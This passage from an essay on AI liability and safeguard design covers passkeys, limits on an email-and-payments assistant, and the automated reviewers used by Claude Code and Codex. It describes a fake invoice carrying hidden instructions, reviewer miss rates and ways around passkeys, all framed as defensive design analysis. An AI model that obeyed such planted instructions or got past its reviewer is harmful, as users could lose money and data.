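Some of these people have other options. In the EU, the rental applicant might claim compensation under data protection law if the landlord or the software company used inaccurate information about her. A company can sue for negligence over a break-in, and Priya's firm can sue under its contract for damages up to the cap. Either business could also have bought insurance, if an insurer was willing to cover AI.

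A right to compensation is also worth little if nobody can pay. Article 8(5) of the EU directive allows governments to set up funds for people who can't get compensation because the company is insolvent, but it doesn't require them to. The directive also doesn't cover free models that volunteers publish as a hobby.

If no law, contract or insurance policy applies, the loss stays with whoever suffered it. That is often the end user, but it may also be an outsider such as the caterer. A large firm can bargain with its AI supplier for better terms, and a bank can demand test results. The caterer has only a negligence claim, which many courts would reject.

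## What product design should assume about users

Laws and contracts settle who pays after something goes wrong, but designers decide beforehand how much depends on the user's attention. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers, two of which bear directly on what designers can expect of users.

Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Users soon complain if a designer forgets to permit something they need, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until it causes damage. If Priya's firm had listed the databases its coding agent could open, instead of those it couldn't, the agent couldn't have opened the customer database that nobody thought to mention.

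"Psychological acceptability" means protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly by habit, and should match how they think about what they are protecting. Priya thinks in terms of test records and customers, but her prompt showed her a command and a truncated name.

In *Security Design* (2016), sixteen years after calling people the weakest link, Schneier told his profession to stop trying to fix the user. He wanted security that works "given (or despite) what people do". He argued that rewording warnings or colouring them red doesn't help because people have learned that most warnings mean nothing. One of the blog readers who disagreed pointed out that criminals phone employees, pretend to speak for the chief executive and ask for a transfer, so employees still need to be told about the trick. That's true, but a company can also require a second person to approve large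 transfers, so one deceived employee can't send the money alone.

### The safety engineer's order of preference

Safety engineers rank precautions by how well they work. The US Department of Defense's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), tells designers to eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they should change the design to make accidents rarer or milder, then add devices that interrupt an accident, then add alarms. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last.

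The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks workplace precautions similarly, with measures that work "without significant human interaction" at the top. A factory that cleans parts with a toxic solvent can switch to soap and water. If it can't, it can enclose the machine or hand out masks, but a mask protects only a worker who wears it properly on every shift.

The order of preference allows for cost and feasibility. The Department of Defense says designers should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective gear where an accident could kill someone or cost $1 million or more. The case of the man with two medicines easily meets that threshold, but a firm's $100,000 loss doesn't. The standard wouldn't rule out relying on Priya's care, but the developer would still have to look for a better safeguard first.

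The EU's AI Act sets a similar order of priority for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Most of what AI companies ask of users in their terms, such as checking answers and supervising agents, comes last in that order.

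### How passwords moved up the list

For decades, organisations protected accounts with rules for users to follow. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains why requiring capital letters, numbers and symbols in passwords helped less than expected. Someone who would have chosen "password" picks "Password1" if the rule requires a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers know this and guess accordingly. A complicated password is also as easy to steal with a fake login page as a simple one.

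NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid password complexity rules and regular forced changes, which NIST had only advised against in 2017. A website must still force a change if there is evidence that the password was stolen. It must also reject common and previously leaked passwords, limit wrong guesses, store passwords in a form that is hard to crack, and let people use password managers. The one demanding task left to users is creating a password of at least 15 characters when there is no second check, and a password manager can do that for them.

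NIST has also dropped a login method that closely resembles an approval prompt. A code appeared on the user's computer and phone, and the user was supposed to press "approve" only if the two matched. People approved without comparing them, and attackers sent repeated requests until someone accepted one to make the requests stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, for example by typing it. Choosing the code from a short list doesn't count, because the user might guess.

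Passkeys go further by removing the secret that a fake page could capture. When Priya sets one up with her bank, her phone creates a pair of matching keys, gives the bank the public one and keeps the private one. At each login, the bank sends a new random challenge. Priya unlocks her phone with a fingerprint or PIN, the phone signs the challenge with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A thief who recorded that signature couldn't reuse it, because the next challenge would be different.

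The passkey is also tied to the bank's web address, which Priya's phone checks in full every time. If an email sends her to a fake site whose address differs by three letters, a difference as small as the one she missed at the thirty-first prompt, her phone has no key for it. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

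*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews attacks on passkeys and tests two of them. To defeat the passkey itself, an attacker had to compromise the victim's device or be physically close. The easy attacks bypassed the passkey. For example, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the victim that passkeys aren't working and ask for the old password, which many sites still accept. The attacker can then log in and register a new passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes the password. A company that adds passkeys but keeps passwords as a fallback therefore leaves much of the risk in place.

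Passkeys also save people work. Britain's NCSC, which now recommends them as the default, says logging in with a passkey is up to eight times faster than entering a password and then a code.

### An assistant that reads email and spends money

Suppose Daniel has an AI assistant that reads his email and pays his household bills. He receives an email that looks like a $1,900 invoice from his plumber but lists a criminal's account number. The email also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to forward a year of his bank statements to a stranger.

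The developer can remove some of the danger by limiting what the assistant can read and send. The assistant needs to see bills and travel bookings, but it doesn't need password-reset messages, which would let an attacker take over Daniel's other accounts. It can still draft replies if the developer blocks it from sending anything to an address he has never written to. With that block in place, the assistant can't send his bank statements to the attacker, even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction.

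The next safeguard is to split the assistant into two isolated parts. The first reads messages but can't spend money. It passes only a payee, an account number, an amount and a due date to the second part, which pays bills but never sees the messages. This keeps a command hidden in an invoice from reaching the part that pays, but false details, such as a wrong account number, can still get through because they fit in the ordinary fields.

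Daniel's bank can limit the damage from a lie by capping the assistant's spending at $500 a month and holding payments to new accounts for a day, so that he can cancel them. The bank should enforce the cap itself, because a deceived assistant might ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Daniel would log in to the bank to pay larger bills himself. The developer can also have the assistant book refundable fares and move deleted messages to a folder that keeps them for a month.

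A second model can review each payment, and the assistant can ask the user only about payments to new accounts. A user who pays 20 bills a month, two of them to new accounts, would answer 24 questions a year instead of 240. Each question should describe the decision in the user's terms, such as "This invoice is from your plumber, but the account isn't the one you paid in March."

The table shows the estimated loss from the false invoice as the developer adds these safeguards. The estimates assume that Daniel approves 86% of bad requests when prompts are constant, as Anthropic's testers did, and 40% when they are few and plain, as Yan's participants did. They also assume that the automated review misses 17% of bad payments, a rate taken from a real product, and that Daniel or the bank catches half of those that still get through during the delay, which is a guess.

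| Safeguards | Chance the criminal gets paid | Most he can take in a month | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt for every payment | 86% | $1,900 | $1,630 |
| Adding the cap | 86% | $500 | $430 |
| Adding automated review | 15% | $500 | $73 |
| Asking only about new accounts | 7% | $500 | $34 |
| Adding the one-day delay | 3% | $500 | $17 |

The cap removes about three-quarters of the expected loss even if Daniel notices nothing. The lower rows are too optimistic, because an invoice good enough to pass the review will probably fool Daniel too. The cap works either way, though a criminal could still bill him $490 every month until somebody noticed.

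Daniel also has to say what he wants, such as which bills to pay automatically. Yan found that most people put off such choices, so the developer should ship cautious default settings that work for someone who never opens the menu.

### How automated review works

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, which is now the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans. The agent may read and search files freely. It may edit files within the current project because programmers' tools can restore earlier versions. Riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to a second model that allows or blocks them.

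The model that reviews the agent's actions receives the user's request and the action the agent is about to take. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they might contain planted instructions. A separate filter scans those files and pages and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

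The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. In tests of an early version, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second step cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions the reviewer let through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

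After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is available, it stops instead.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the internet, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes. This follows the safety engineer's order well because the limits on access still apply if the reviewer is fooled. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise recommended at launch that people keep using isolated environments.

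### Warnings about doubtful answers

The usual notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, five of them wrong, and she has time to check ten. If she picks ten at random, she will find an average of 0.5 errors. If the chatbot marks ten answers as doubtful, including three of the wrong ones, she can check those ten and find three errors. But she may also trust the other two wrong answers more because they are unmarked.

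Experiments suggest that specific signals help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

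Two studies from 2025 tested how the explanations and sources that accompany an AI's answer affect people's trust in it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the models' accuracy, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewording explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

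These signals are only as good as the model's ability to judge its own reliability, and they are still warnings in the safety engineer's order. For the man with two medicines, the developer could do better by having the chatbot look up the combination in a maintained database. If the chatbot finds nothing, it can tell him so and give him a pharmacist's number.

### When safeguards fail or get in the way

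Automated review makes mistakes too, and the 17% may understate how many. Anthropic measured it on only 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed. The same automated reviewer also serves every customer, so an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same trick on all of them, whereas people's lapses vary more from person to person.

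Anthropic warns that the feature is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. That is a reason to keep such review for the few decisions that deserve it, but not to bring back prompts for everything, because the testers who saw those prompts missed far more than 17%.

Users may also lose skill. In a 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń, Polish doctors who were used to AI assistance found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared different patients before and after, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the worry applies to Claude Code, which hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks, when the task is probably at its most confusing and the user is out of practice. The autopilot of Flight 447 also handed over control at a bad moment. Unlike an autopilot, a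 coding agent can wait, so the developer can make it pause and show the user what it tried and why the reviewer blocked it.

Some products deliberately limit users' control. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code suspends a user's broadest standing permissions, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass the reviewer. Experts may resent this and should be able to choose another mode. If the cautious setting is the default and experts have to change it, the people who take the extra risk are more likely to understand it.

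People get rid of safeguards that annoy them, as American drivers did with the 1974 seat belt lock. OpenAI likewise writes that a "slow, noisy, or cumbersome" system "will be bypassed". It therefore set its automated code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, although the reviewer then missed somewhat more real problems. Anthropic sees a similar drawback in sandboxes, which it calls safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer can do some of that work once for all users.

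### Who pays when the check fails

Anthropic says that in auto mode Claude makes permission decisions "on your behalf", yet its consumer terms still make the user responsible for every action. When users approved each command, the company could at least point to their approval. If the automated reviewer allows a deletion, the user has no chance to see the request or refuse it.

Anthropic also chose how cautious the reviewer should be. Letting through more dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer false alarms may well have been sensible, because a check doesn't protect users who can't tolerate it. But the company made that choice using test results its customers didn't have, and it can change the setting for all of them at once. On Calabresi's reasoning, it should bear at least part of the resulting loss.

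A company might then avoid liability by offering no check at all. Courts could prevent this by treating a missing safeguard as a possible design defect. The user's own choices should also count, since someone who switches off the review, raises a spending cap or overrides a specific warning has taken on a risk they would not have faced under the default settings.

NIST offers a partial model for handling the risks that remain. It lets organisations send login codes over the telephone network, which is less secure, but recognises that customers may not understand or control the danger. Organisations that do this must therefore offer a safer alternative, explain the risk clearly, include the danger to customers in their own risk assessments and plan to replace the method, though NIST doesn't require them to compensate anyone.

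An AI company could accept similar duties and record who made each decision. If auto mode had let Priya's agent delete the customer database, the log would show that the reviewer, not Priya, approved the deletion.
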